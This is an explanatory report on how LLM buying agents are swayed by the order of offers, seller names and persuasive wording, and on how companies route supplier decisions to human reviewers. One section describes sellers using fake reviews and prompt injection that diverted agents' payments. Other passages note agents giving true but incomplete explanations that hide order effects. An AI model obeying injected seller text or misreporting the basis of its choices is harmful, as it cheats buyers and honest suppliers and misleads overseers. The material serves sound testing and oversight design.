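*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft Research in which LLM agents represent both buyers and sellers. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, sees their names and descriptions, and messages them to ask about prices and facilities. The businesses' agents answer and can send a proposal with a price. The customer's agent then pays for the proposal it prefers.

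The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and otherwise it was worth nothing. For example, if the average price is $20, a customer who pays $18 for a meal that meets every requirement gains $22, but one who pays $18 and doesn't get the outdoor seating they required loses $18.

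The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open models. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. They did less well when they had to write their own searches. Returning 100 results instead of three cut customers' gains in the larger restaurant market by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

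The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect than the order of the search results. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference for the first proposal when choosing a contractor, taking it 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal, Hua and colleagues report that answering first typically gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in GPT-4.1's case it was only 4.5-fold.

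The researchers gave the models search results that listed three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the business in third place in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

A likely explanation is that the agents accepted the first satisfactory offer without waiting for the rest. This saves time, but the customer loses out if a better offer is still on its way. Bansal, Hua and colleagues suspect that this happened with the long lists, because agents that wrote to more unsuitable businesses received more poor offers early. They did not test this explanation separately.

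Purchasing software can prevent the problem by collecting quotes until a deadline and only then showing them to the agent. But the agent still reads them in some order, and the order can also affect its choice.

### ACES and the place on the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, first published in August 2025, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied how AI agents choose between competing products in a mock online shop called ACES. The agent must choose one of eight products, shown on a page in two rows of four. The page contains all the information the agent needs, so it does not have to wait for anything.

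The researchers took real Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. For each category they created 500 pages, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. From the agents' choices they estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score, U. The chance that an agent chooses product *i* is then

e^(Uᵢ) ÷ (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(U₈)).

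For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score and the second column adds 0.557, compared with the bottom right corner. Together they add 1.781, and e^1.781 is about 5.9, so Claude would choose a product in that position about 5.9 times as often as an identical one in the bottom right corner.

The table applies the same calculation to eight identical products. If position had no effect, each would win 12.5% of the time.

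| Model | Top left corner | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 27.0% (top row, second column) | 3.4% (bottom row, first column) |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 37.4% (top row, first column) | 4.2% (bottom row, third column) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | 20.1% (top row, third column) | 5.8% (bottom row, second column) |

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. A seller that paid for the top left corner would gain a great deal with GPT-4.1 and nothing with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 113% more with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% more with GPT-4.1 and 17% more with Gemini 2.5 Flash without being chosen less often.

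Adding a tenth of a star to a product's rating raised its chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%, depending on the model. A supplier could therefore lose many orders if a false complaint lowered its rating slightly. But when one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials.

Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but it weakened Gemini's preference for the top row by about a third. Telling them both to ignore position and to put price first made them much more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 Nano choose between Amazon sellers of the same product. The model chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and only 70% of the time when told to focus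 on price.

Page layout was not the main cause either. Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain list of product data without images, similar to what purchasing software would supply. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

### When the model changes

During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the release clearly favoured those in the top row. The products' shares also changed, although the products were the same. One Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp became the most popular.

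A model's behavior can also change under the same name. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their August tests in late September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but the released Gemini model's preference for the top row had grown.

If a buyer's agent changed in this way, a supplier could lose orders overnight without changing anything itself. Like Amazon's vendors in March 2019, it would not be able to tell whether the cause was a policy or a fault. The buyer might not know either, unless it had kept some old quotes and gave them to the new model to compare its choices with the earlier ones.

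### First, second or last

Order also affected choices in other experiments, but the favoured position varied. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products on separate web pages. When the products had equal ratings, or equal ratings and prices, 13 of the models were sensitive to the order. Most of these favoured the product they viewed second, but GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first. A supplier therefore cannot rely on being first to protect itself.

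The same study suggests that people are less sensitive than AI agents to the order of options. Thirty people made 50 choices each, and order changed their choices by only 4 percentage points, which could have been chance. But they saw only pairs whose ratings and prices could differ, and on those pairs order had a significant effect on just four of the 17 models. The comparison therefore favours people less than it first appears to. In the choice task of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), an option's position influenced people more than it influenced AI agents, so handing the decision to a person does not necessarily remove the bias.

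In an October 2026 study, Buecheler and colleagues measured order effects in choices between two headphones or two coffee machines. GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. This average is modest partly because many trials included a strong sales phrase or a large price difference, which left less room for order to matter. When the phrase was weak, the share rose to about 65%. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the first option about 97% of the time.

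The researchers also measured how much more expensive the first product had to be to lose the advantage of its position. They showed each model two identical products without sales phrases and steadily raised the price of the first. At equal prices, every model nearly always chose the first. A premium of at most 3.2% cancelled the advantage for the models that responded to price. The premium needed was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that barely responded to price.

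These premiums are much smaller than most of those in ACES, probably because the products here differed only in price, while the ACES products differed in many ways at once. In a purchasing department, the order in which offers appear will probably matter most when the offers are nearly equal or hard to compare, such as when one supplier is cheaper and another delivers sooner.

More reasoning seems to reduce position bias. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five LLMs at different levels of reasoning effort and found that position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. A buyer that uses a cheap, fast setting for its many small purchases may therefore get more of this bias in the purchases that staff are least likely to check.

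### The seller's name

An agent can also favour a seller because of its name or website. Song and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 12 models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests. The researchers paired results from different websites that met the same requirements.

Every model preferred some websites to others. To see whether this preference could outweigh the quality of an offer, the researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better item came from a disliked one. This fell to 2% when the websites were reversed. Both figures are medians across the models and types of search.

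The websites might still have differed in ways the requirements did not cover, so the researchers took pairs of equally suitable items and swapped only the website names. The models chose the same shopping item between 19 and 65 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred name. The effect was smaller for hotels and academic papers.

Missing information was one cause of agents' preference for certain websites. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred website by assuming it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Purchasing staff can apply this by requiring every supplier to fill in the same fields before the agent compares them.

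Training can create such a preference too. Song and colleagues trained three small models on examples in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases even when both products were equally good. A company that trained an agent on its past contract awards could similarly teach it to favour established suppliers over new firms with equal offers.

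### How sellers influence the agent

Some sellers will try to exploit these habits. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues added misleading text to some businesses' descriptions. The text included false awards, invented customer reviews, warnings about competitors and prompt injection (text written to look like an instruction to the agent).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strong form of prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to manipulate. Prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business, so the honest businesses lost the orders even though their offers had not changed.

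Sellers can also gain by rewording product titles truthfully. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a second AI agent was told to rewrite one product's title in each category using only real features. The rewritten products gained an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, so most of the gain came from a few products. A mouse pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 when its new title mentioned its size and its non-slip, waterproof surface earlier. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude and had no clear effect with Gemini.

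Buecheler and colleagues measured how much more an AI buyer would pay for a product because of a single sentence. With GPT-4o, a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen the product offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a $130 item. A recommendation by audio experts offset 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so relevance affected the model's choices. A warning that few were left offset only 1.6%.

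It can be reasonable to pay more for a product that experts really do recommend, but it is a mistake to accept the seller's word for it. Wording alone also had an effect. GPT-4o preferred a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" to one that 1 in 10 return, even when the first cost 22.3% more, although both statements describe the same fact.

A buyer can limit this influence by separating what the supplier wrote from what the buyer has checked. Part of the experiment in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* tests whether agents make this distinction. In one example, the buyer's approved document allows a lead time of up to 10 days, while a supplier's document recommends allowing 13. The agent must follow the buyer's document, even though the supplier's is also marked as approved.

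The order in which a marketplace lists its sellers may determine how much harm persuasive descriptions do. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated this with a formula in place of an LLM, using biases based on ACES and other studies. When the marketplace ranked sellers by quality, sellers' efforts to improve their descriptions left buyers 9.6% better off. When the marketplace could also learn to sell the top positions, buyers ended up 37.1% worse off. The first result depends on better sellers earning more and being able to spend more on their descriptions, which may not be true of a small manufacturer with good parts and no marketing staff.

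### How far this applies to business purchasing

Most of these tests concern consumer goods or services. A factory that buys hydraulic seals has technical drawings, fixed requirements and perhaps a long history with each supplier, whereas the basic ACES instruction was only to choose a good product for a typical person. Clear criteria should reduce the effect of position, as the instruction to put price first did.

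Many of the models are also out of date, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistakes. Song and colleagues' study is better evidence that the problem persists, but it left out the strongest models of late 2026 and measured the effect of names rather than order.

A blog post, *Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends*, reports a test closer to how a company awards a contract. A procurement assistant for an invented firm compared four proposals to supply AI computing services. The proposals differed only in the vendor's name (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Z.ai), and the author rotated their order. Over more than 5,000 trials with four models, the assistant's recommendations changed when it was told which company had made it. This conflict of interest is real but unusual, since few suppliers also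 make the model that judges their proposals.

Supply Chain Now summarizes a 2026 *Journal of Business Logistics* paper by McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo on how much LLM scores vary in supplier evaluations. According to the summary, AI is good at identifying qualified suppliers but still struggles to pick the best one. Order would matter most at that second step, when every remaining supplier is acceptable.

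Simulations of whole businesses are more realistic but cannot easily isolate one cause. *Business Arena* (2026) gives agents supplier offers based on data from the wholesale site Alibaba, with minimum orders, stock levels and delivery times. The agents can learn which suppliers are unreliable and replace them, which was impossible in the one-off choices. Fan and colleagues found that in *E-Commerce Bench*, the 48 honest suppliers that conceded least in bargaining made up 11% of honest suppliers but received 4.8% of the money spent with that group. This result does not show a bias by itself, because it may be sensible to prefer suppliers that cut their prices.

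### A better quote that arrives second

Suppose a factory needs 500 seals within 14 days and will pay up to $13 each. At 9:00 its agent asks two approved suppliers for quotes.

| | Supplier C | Supplier D |
|---|---|---|
| Quote arrives | 9:05 | 9:50 |
| Price per seal | $12.40 | $11.80 |
| Delivery time | 10 days | 7 days |
| Past deliveries on time | 91% | 97% |

Supplier C uses software to answer requests. At Supplier D, an engineer first spends 45 minutes checking the drawing to make sure that the seals will fit. C's quote meets every requirement, so an agent that takes the first acceptable offer places the order with C at 9:06, and D loses the order because of the time it spent checking. The factory pays $6,200 instead of $5,900, waits three days longer and uses the less punctual supplier.

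Now suppose the software holds all quotes until noon but lists them in order of arrival. The agent sees both quotes, and chooses D 90% of the time when D is listed first but only 60% when D is listed second. Over 40 similar orders a year, D would win about 36 if it were always listed first, but it is always listed second, so it wins about 24. A scorecard will not explain the 12 or so orders D lost by being listed second, since all of its deliveries were good.

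### Checking the choice by shuffling

The agent might not mention the order in its explanation. After choosing C, it could write that C met the specification, offered an acceptable price and responded promptly. All of this is true, and a manager who read it would have no reason to object.

The ACES agents had to explain their reasoning before they chose, but the position of an option still affected their choices. When they overlooked the best option, they sometimes dismissed its lower price as a display error or a temporary discount, or called the difference insignificant. Explanations can still be useful because they can reveal assumptions. The agents that assumed a website was cheap said so, and a reviewer could have checked. But a plausible explanation does not prove that the agent would have made the same choice if the options had been listed in a different order.

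To test whether the order of quotes affects an agent's choice, the buyer can give it the same two quotes, from sellers C and D, many times, half with C first and half with D first. Each trial must start afresh so that the agent does not see its earlier answers. If D wins 90 of 100 trials when it comes first and 60 of 100 when it comes second, the order must be affecting the choice, because nothing else has changed. Ten trials in each order would be too few, since a result of nine wins against six could easily be luck.

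The buyer should look at the two results separately, because combined they show D winning 150 times out of 200, which looks like a sound preference for the better supplier and hides the problem. With four suppliers, four rotations are enough to put each one in every position. To test whether the agent prefers the first offer it receives, the buyer has to change the arrival times, because an agent that decides at 9:06 never sees offers that arrive later.

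Shuffling live quotes would give suppliers C and D equal chances of being listed first, but the better supplier could still lose. If the winner changes with the order of the quotes, it is safer to use the LLM only to extract the figures and have ordinary software compare the prices, delivery times and records by a fixed formula.

Shuffling the quotes also doesn't reveal biases unrelated to their order. If the agent prefers C's name or the way C writes its quotes, C may win in every order and the choice will look reliable. The buyer can test for this by swapping the names on the two quotes, as Song and colleagues did with websites. The buyer can also replace the names with codes and the sales text with the same set of fields for both suppliers.

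## Which suppliers need human review: Walmart and Ford

Shuffling quotes can show a buyer that its agent sometimes chooses badly. The buyer must still decide which of the agent's decisions a person should check, because a large company makes too many to check them all. Tiered review assigns decisions to different levels of human approval according to their stakes. The obvious measure of the stakes is how much the buyer spends with a supplier. The alternative is dependence, meaning how much the buyer would lose if the supplier stopped delivering.

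The evidence on spending comes from Walmart, where software negotiates real contracts, and from simulated negotiations between LLM agents. The evidence on dependence comes from a mathematical model that Ford ran on its own purchasing data, and from a real chip shortage. No AI agent dropped a supplier in any of these cases.

### Walmart leaves small contracts to software

Large companies usually negotiate only with their major suppliers, which make up about 20% of suppliers and 80% of spending, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. The others get a standard contract, because a slightly better price from a small supplier would not pay for the buyer's time. Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate with many of these smaller suppliers.

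According to Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, the customer's staff first tell Pactum what they want on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees. They also say which of these they would trade for another, and set limits that the software may not cross. A chatbot then asks the supplier questions to find out what it values, and looks for the deal that is worth most to the customer while still suiting the supplier.

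Suppose Walmart's staff decide that paying a supplier 30 days sooner is worth a 2% discount. The chatbot can then offer that trade at once to a supplier of shop fittings that wants its money earlier. Requests outside the limits go to the customer's staff, according to Pactum's *Capture savings*.

Besides earlier payment, the software can offer a supplier more sales, a wider range of products, or 60 days' written notice of termination. The notice replaces a clause that lets Walmart end the contract at will, the kind of clause the Department of Veterans Affairs used to cancel its contracts. Like the notice the UK grocery code requires, it gives a supplier time to contest being dropped by mistake.

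People choose which suppliers to approach and what the software may trade, but they do not negotiate individual deals. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the results as deterministic, so the software should never surprise the buyer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* calls Pactum's current products LLM agents, which are less predictable, so the limits people set now matter more.

### The pilot and the later figures

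Walmart began with a 2021 pilot in Canada, involving 89 suppliers of goods and services for Walmart's own use. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the negotiation software reached agreement with 64% of them, compared with the 20% Walmart had hoped for. It took 11 days on average and saved 1.5%. DeWitt was a Walmart executive, so this is partly the company's own account.

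By April 2023 Walmart had used AI to reach deals with about 68% of the suppliers it had approached, saving 3% on average, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech account of a Bloomberg story. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that the software could negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once. MIT Sloan Management Review reports average savings of 7% to 10% after Walmart extended the software to mid-sized suppliers and more countries.

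These savings do not prove that the software negotiates better than people. Many of the suppliers had previously received standard contracts, so the comparison was often with no negotiation at all. Pactum also had a financial reason to close deals. Kahn reports that in 2021 its customers paid either a share of their first-year gains or a fee of $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation.

A supplier can keep delivering after a negotiation fails, which makes automation fairly safe for small contracts. In an example on Pactum's website, a supplier turns down a new payment method and stays on the old one, and the customer can approach the supplier again later.

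Walmart has since given the software more to do. By July 2025 it was using AI to agree replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). At the shipping company Maersk, by contrast, a person approved the final agreement. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) reported that Walmart used Pactum for payment terms and price discounts. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) stresses that such deals are binding and that companies are still working out how to govern the agents. A case study from Thunderbird, a business school, mentions that Walmart and Maersk had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

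The move into replenishment weakens the case for sorting decisions by value alone, because a low-margin product can be hard to replace and a shop needs it on the shelf every day.

### AI agents bargaining without approval

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* deliberately tested LLM agents without the approval layers, databases for checking costs, rules for referring difficult cases and human sign-off that they would have in a company. It covered 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

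In each negotiation, a seller that could make a product for $30 bargained with a buyer that could resell it for $60. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and if they failed, both earned nothing. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The researchers told the agents to reject any deal they expected to lose money on.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the main negotiations. When each model negotiated with itself, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making deals 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6% of the time, and the strongest group never. When the strongest models from different companies negotiated with one another, three of 1,440 deals were loss-making.

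Most of the losses came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. Suppose a buyer expects demand of about 40 units and orders exactly 40. It might calculate revenue of 40 × $60 = $2,400 and agree to pay $2,300. But demand will sometimes fall below 40, and when demand is higher, the buyer still has only 40 units to sell. If demand follows a bell curve with the spread used in the study, the buyer will sell about 36 units on average and take in about $2,160, an expected loss of about $140.

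Agents that made such mistakes often sounded confident, so a manager who read only their messages could easily have approved the deal. A short program that recalculates the expected profit would catch the error more reliably. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends this check for weaker models, along with a cap on rounds and a rule for referring stalled negotiations.

A person who checks one contract at a time would miss some effects. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received 70% of the combined profit with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. A supplier could therefore get worse terms because a buyer switched AI companies, even if every contract looked reasonable.

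Negotiations also almost always ended in a deal in *E-Commerce Bench*, the simulation of online shops. Fan and colleagues counted 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, and only 73 ended without a deal. The agent turned the supplier down in 72 of these. The models also left 10.9% of sessions unfinished, opening them during the year and never returning. A real supplier might keep capacity free while waiting for an answer.

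In both experiments, agents seldom rejected a supplier they were negotiating with. The greater danger was overpaying, and spending is a sensible measure of that risk. If an agent pays 10% too much on a $20,000 contract, the buyer wastes about $2,000. But mistakenly dropping a supplier can cost far more than the contract is worth, because a factory may need the supplier's part to make something much more valuable.

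### How Ford measures dependence

Ford had the opposite problem from Walmart. It wanted to know which suppliers deserved the most attention from its staff. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers and Ford employees spent three years building a model to identify them.

Ford bought parts directly from 1,400 companies with 4,400 sites. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a firm that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to halt one of its most profitable product lines worldwide. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of every direct supplier site would take two or three years and be out of date by the end.

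Simchi-Levi and colleagues calculated how much Ford would lose if a given site stopped. A traditional analysis starts instead with the probability of each fire, flood or strike, which is very hard to estimate for rare events. The cause usually makes little difference to the loss, because a car plant that runs out of sensors stands still whether a flood or the company's own software stopped the deliveries. A buyer can therefore also use the method to estimate the loss from dropping a supplier by mistake.

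The method depends on two lengths of time:

- Time to recover is how long a stopped site takes to work fully again. For a dropped supplier, it is the time until that supplier or a replacement can deliver.
- Time to survive is how long the buyer can meet all demand without the site, by using its stock and other sources.

The buyer loses nothing if it can survive at least as long as recovery takes. If recovery takes longer, the loss grows with each extra day.

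Suppliers tend to be too optimistic about how quickly they could recover from a disruption. Ford therefore first calculated its "time to survive", meaning how long it could keep operating without a given supplier, and questioned the supplier closely if that time was short. For many suppliers, it was less than a week.

### Calculating the lost profit

A stopped site does not always stop the factory. Ford might have spare stock, buy more from another supplier or use its remaining parts in its most profitable cars. The model looks for the response that loses the least profit. In its simplest form, it has to

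minimise Σⱼ fⱼlⱼ

subject to

Σᵢ yᵢⱼ + lⱼ ≥ dⱼt − sⱼ for each product *j*,

Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢt for each plant *i* that can still work,

where no quantity may be negative.

Here *t* is the time to recover. During that time, the company makes yᵢⱼ units of product *j* at plant *i* and fails to supply lⱼ units. Each missing unit reduces profit by fⱼ. Daily demand is dⱼ, the stock of finished products is sⱼ, and plant *i* can make cᵢ units a day. The first condition means that production and lost sales together must cover the demand that stock cannot meet. The second keeps each plant within its capacity.

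The fuller model also follows parts through the supply chain. If making one unit of product *j* takes rₖⱼ parts of type *k*, the number of finished units uⱼ cannot exceed

(Σᵢ yᵢⱼ) ÷ rₖⱼ

for any type of part. In this version, yᵢⱼ is the number of parts of that type that site *i* sends to make product *j*. With 400 wheels and 90 steering wheels, for example, a factory can build only 90 cars, because the steering wheels run out first.

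The model calculates the time to survive by setting lost sales to zero and finding the largest possible *t*. The researchers repeated these calculations one site at a time, setting that site's production to zero.

Suppose a part costs $0.50 and goes into 2,000 cars a day, each of which earns the manufacturer $3,000. The stock lasts 10 days and a replacement supplier needs 60. If the manufacturer drops the supplier by mistake and cannot reinstate it, it loses 50 days of production:

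50 × 2,000 × $3,000 = $300 million.

Over 250 working days a year, the manufacturer spends $250,000 on the part. If people reviewed only suppliers paid more than $1 million a year, the software could drop this one without human approval, even though the possible loss is 1,200 times the yearly spending on the part.

The $300 million is an upper estimate, because the manufacturer might make up some of the lost production with overtime later. Holding another 50 days' stock would cost 50 × 2,000 × $0.50 = $50,000, plus storage, and would prevent the whole loss if the figures are right.

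### Cheap parts with large losses

Ford's results show that the example is realistic. In one analysis of 4,534 sites, 2,773 (61%) could have stopped without any loss of vehicle production, while a stoppage at any of another 408 (9%) would have had a very high impact. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found no correlation between the profit Ford would lose if a site stopped and the amount it spent there. According to MIT News, the suppliers that could hurt Ford's profits most provided relatively cheap components.

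One of these was a low-cost sensor. Ford's purchasing staff gave it little attention because they spent so little on it, but many vehicles depended on it. After the analysis, the staff recognised how few sources they had for it and prepared a plan.

The model also shifted more of Ford's attention to 1,500 other sites. A two-week stop at one of the newly identified high-impact sites would have cost Ford between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue. Ford had been monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would have had little effect. Sorting sites by how much the company depends on them could therefore save staff time as well as find hidden risks.

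Suppliers of expensive parts can be critical too. Seats and instrument panels cost a lot, and Ford typically bought each of them from a single supplier. A rule based on spending would refer these suppliers to a person but miss the sensor's supplier. Ford also had less power over makers of cheap parts, since a customer that spends little can hardly insist that a supplier open a second factory.

These losses are calculated estimates, and Ford employees were among the researchers. The model assumes that the company responds in the best possible way, which it might not manage during a real shortage. It also ignores the cost of rerouting materials and changing over production lines. But ranking suppliers takes less precision than estimating dollar losses. If the estimate for the $0.50 part were ten times too high, the possible loss would still be $30 million.

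### The Nexperia shortage of 2025

A shortage of chips from Nexperia tested the same idea in late 2025. Nexperia is a Dutch manufacturer owned by China's Wingtech. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company, citing serious problems with its management. On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Neither AI nor a buyer dropping a supplier caused the shortage.

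Nexperia makes simple components, such as diodes and transistors, that car plants need even though many cost only a few cents. In late October Honda halted production at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, and reduced output in the United States and Canada. The pressure eased in November, when China allowed some exports to resume and the Dutch government suspended its order.

Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker usually has to test and approve a replacement before using it. A rule based on spending would have ranked these chips far below seats and engines. Comparing the time needed to replace them with how long the stock on hand would last would have given a much better warning.

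The shortage also shows that a rule covering only direct suppliers can miss companies that carmakers depend on. Carmakers often receive Nexperia's chips inside larger components made by other firms, so its name may not appear in their purchasing records. Ford also had trouble identifying its indirect suppliers, because its direct suppliers were reluctant to reveal whom they bought from. An agent that switched to a different maker of control units could increase a carmaker's dependence on one chip factory without anyone noticing.

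A mistaken drop would usually do less damage than the Nexperia shortage, when many buyers were competing for the same replacements. If one carmaker stops ordering by mistake, the supplier still has a working factory and may be able to resume deliveries within days. The damage therefore depends mainly on whether the buyer notices the mistake in time to reverse it.

### A rule for choosing the reviewer

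A review rule should be based first on dependence, then on whether the buyer can reverse the decision, and last on spending. In the table below, the software applies the first row that fits. The amounts and times are examples, and each company would have to set its own.

| Condition | Who must approve the drop |
|---|---|
| The buyer could not last as long as a replacement takes plus ten days, or nobody knows these times | An engineer from the affected plant and a senior buyer |
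| The buyer could not cheaply reverse the decision before its stock runs out | A buyer who knows the supplier |
| Yearly spending exceeds $1 million | The buyer responsible for that type of purchase |
| None of these applies | Nobody in advance; the software acts, logs its reasons and tells the supplier, and staff check a sample |

The extra ten days allow for suppliers' optimism. A supplier with missing information gets the strictest review, so the software cannot treat an empty field as permission. Hospitals and other public services would also have to count the harm to patients or users, because lost profit is a poor measure of that harm.

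Four invented suppliers show how the rule differs from one based on spending:

| Supplier of | Stock lasts | Replacement takes | Easy to reverse? | Yearly spending | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 car part | 10 days | 60 days | Yes | $250,000 | Engineer and senior buyer |
| Moulded trim | 40 days | 25 days | No, the supplier would scrap its moulds | $60,000 | Buyer who knows the supplier |
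| Cardboard boxes | 20 days | 5 days | Yes | $3 million | Buyer responsible for packaging |
| Cleaning cloths | 20 days | 3 days | Yes | $8,000 | Nobody in advance |

A limit of $1 million on its own would send only the cardboard boxes to a person.

How easily a decision can be reversed depends on the action as well as the supplier. Delaying one order is usually easy to undo. Ending a contract is harder to undo because the supplier may sell its capacity to someone else or lay off staff, as several contractors did after the Department of Veterans Affairs cancelled their work. If an agent makes a series of small cuts, the software should add them up and apply the rule to the total.

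The company also has to keep the times up to date. Ford regularly loaded new stock figures into its model and alerted staff when the possible loss passed a set level. Dropping one supplier can make another critical. If two firms make the same part and each could replace the other, losing either is harmless, but an agent that drops both in the same week may stop the factory. Each drop should therefore trigger a new calculation for the remaining suppliers.

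The agent should not decide whether its own actions need approval. An agent convinced that its supplier is a fraud, like the one in the vending machine simulation, would have little reason to refer the case to a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing human checkpoints into the specification of the whole application. At a checkpoint, the software pauses until a person gives permission. Separate software enforces the limits on the agent, so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. The paper's prototype includes some of these controls, but it does not show how well people review the cases they receive.

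### Do reviewers catch errors?

Most controlled studies of people checking algorithmic advice come from outside purchasing, especially from medicine. They suggest that reviewers miss many errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from an LLM. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. All 44 had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not prevent bad advice from lowering their scores.

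Experienced reviewers make fewer mistakes than inexperienced ones when an AI system's suggestion is wrong, but they still make many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A senior buyer may likewise catch more of a system's errors than a junior one and still approve many of them.

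A more accurate system can make people less careful. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Recruiters with a better AI made less accurate assessments than those with a weaker one, because they put in less effort. Their task is closer to supplier selection than reading mammograms is, because they also judged candidates from documents. An AI purchasing agent that is right 99 times in a row could have the same effect on the person who approves its decisions.

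People can also do harm by overruling good advice. The closest evidence to purchasing is *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), a study of a car parts retailer. Letting staff override the software's stocking recommendations reduced profits by almost 6% on average. However, the overrides increased profits for products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are a poor guide to such products, so the staff may have had information that the software lacked.

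*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better at the task than the AI.

A reviewer with different knowledge is therefore more useful than a second signature. An engineer may know that testing a new seal takes three months, which isn't in any delivery record. This is why the strictest tier in the rule above includes someone from the plant.

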